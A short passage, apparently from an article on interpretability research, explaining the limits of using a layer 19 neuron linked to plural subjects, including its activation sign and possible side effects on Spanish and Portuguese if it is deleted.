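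The same circuit can be misleading outside its task. Someone who used the layer 19 neuron to detect plural subjects in general text would need to account for the sign of its activation. Arora and colleagues suspect that the negative side also responds to other signs of a grammatical subject, such as definiteness. Deleting the neuron could also affect the model's Spanish and Portuguese, and an English-only test wouldn't reveal the damage.
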